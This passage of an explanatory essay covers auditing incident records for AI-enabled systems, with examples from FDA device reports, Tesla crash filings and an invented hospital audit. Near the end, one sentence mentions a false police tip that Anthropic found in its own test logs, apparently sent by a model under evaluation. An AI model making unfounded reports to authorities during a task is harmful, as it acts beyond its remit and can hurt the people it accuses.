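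Such databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong, and for some comparisons that don't require knowing how many times a system was used. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for self-driving and human-driven cars. This can show that one group has an unusually large share of a certain type of crash, but not which group crashes more often.

### What a rising count may mean

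An increase in reports can be hard to interpret, as Reuters' account of a surgical device shows. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the device in its first three years or so. After the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 more by November 2025, including reports of at least 10 injured patients. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

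The reports rose from roughly three a year to 25. The AI may have made the device worse, but Reuters doesn't say how many operations involved the device. If surgeons used it about nine times as often as before, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged.

Surgeons may also have become more willing to report. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a paper on an unrelated treatment, lists "stimulated reporting" among MAUDE's weaknesses, meaning that publicity or lawsuits prompt people to report events they would not otherwise have reported. A new legal duty to report, a wider definition of an incident, and duplicate entries also increase the number of reports.

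An organisation can separate some of these explanations in its own records. If the invented hospital's reports double in a year, it can divide them by the number of letters, then look at a measure that doesn't depend on staff choosing to report, such as the pharmacist's monthly check of 50 random letters. If the error rate in that check is stable while reports per letter rise, staff have probably become better at reporting. But a check of 50 letters a month will detect only a fairly large change in the error rate.

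### How to audit the records

An auditor checks whether the incident records are true by taking a sample of entries and looking for the evidence behind them. To find missing entries, the auditor takes a sample from other sources, such as complaints, and looks for those cases in the incident records. The auditor has to choose both samples, because an organisation that chooses its own will tend to offer the tidiest cases.

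In this invented audit of the hospital and its provider, the hospital has 48 records of incidents and near misses from the past year.

The auditor traces all the serious incidents, and ten of the others chosen at random, back to the evidence. For the allergy incident, the event log should contain the empty reply for letter L-20731. The change record should contain version 2.6 under the incident's number, and the test record should contain the 61 allergy cases, dated before the release. The auditor also compares the date of each incident with the date of its report. When NHTSA made this comparison for Tesla's crash reports, it found that Tesla had filed many of them several months or more after the crash, and it opened an audit query (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

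To check whether the records are complete, the auditor compares them with last year's complaints from patients and family doctors. Of the 30 complaints that describe an incident or near miss with the assistant, only 18, or 60%, appear in the records. If the hospital recorded the same share of all such events, its 48 records would represent about 80 events. The true total is probably higher, because staff are also more likely to notice errors obvious enough to cause a complaint.

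The auditor should check both the records and the event log for periods with no entries. With 48 records a year, the hospital averages four a month. If events occur independently at that rate, the chance that a given month is empty is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, and the chance of at least one empty month in a year is about 20%, so one empty month is weak evidence of missing records. Two particular months in a row would both be empty only about three times in 10,000. If that happens, the auditor should ask whether the responsible person was on leave or the form was broken.

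An auditor can check a recorded score by rerunning a sample of the tests. For example, if the provider's record gives a score of 94% on 1,000 test letters, the auditor draws 100 of them and runs them with the recorded version, settings and instructions. Getting 91 or 96 correct would be unremarkable. If only 85 were correct, chance would be a poor explanation, since a system that is right 94% of the time would do that badly in only about one in 1,000 reruns. If the provider can no longer restore the tested version, the auditor can't confirm the score and should report that.

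For each closed case, the auditor looks for dated proof that staff had met every condition for closing it, such as a passed regression test. A tick next to "resolved" does not count as proof. The auditor can also rerun the regression test on the current version of the system.

An audit report should state the limits of a clean sample. Chincholikar and Chawla, for example, audited their own search by picking 40 incidents for which they had found no specific disclosure and reading all the relevant filings in full. They found nothing they had missed, but they calculate that the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

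That figure is too optimistic for most of the data. Half of the 40 incidents checked came from the 22 with nothing related in the filings, and only 20 came from the 278 with general language. Finding no misses in those 20 is compatible with up to 37 missed disclosures among the 278, which would lower the share of incidents without a specific disclosure from the reported 97.7% to about 86%. The main conclusion would still hold, but an auditor should calculate the limit separately for each group, especially if the samples are unequal.

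### Whether documentation becomes a formality

Some critics expect documentation to become a formality that staff complete to satisfy a rule and nobody uses afterwards. The generic risk language in company filings fits that description, as do 17 crash reports that all have the same notice in place of an account of the crash. A MAUDE report that omits the date, the place and the reporter's occupation may meet a deadline without helping anyone find a fault.

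But companies write these documents for outsiders and have legal and commercial reasons to keep them vague. The documents provide little evidence of whether engineers use their own internal records, which outsiders seldom see.

The evidence that records lead to corrections is also limited. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 AI devices with adverse event reports (39%), compared with 26 of the 655 without any (4%). In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 21 of the 77 devices that appeared in MAUDE or in European safety notices (27%), compared with 22 of the other 826 (2.7%).

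Neither comparison establishes that the reports came before the recalls, although reports may well have prompted some of them. A device that thousands of hospitals use will collect more reports and also give its maker more chances to discover a fault. A careful manufacturer may both report more and recall sooner. The European notices often announce a correction, so some events may be counted twice.

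Individual cases give more direct evidence that a record can lead to a correction. Anthropic, for example, found a false police tip in its own test logs and then cut off internet access for its internal evaluations. Such cases don't show how often records lead to corrections, because companies rarely publish accounts of records that nobody read. Better evidence would come from introducing the same record-keeping at many hospitals in random order and counting how often known errors recur.

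An organisation can check its own files for signs that record-keeping has become a formality. Suppose 30 of the invented hospital's 48 records led to no change. That may be fine if each record gives a reason, such as a harmless error that wasn't worth correcting. If most of the 30 give no reason and nobody has opened them since they were filed, the hospital should shorten the form and name a person who has to act on each record.
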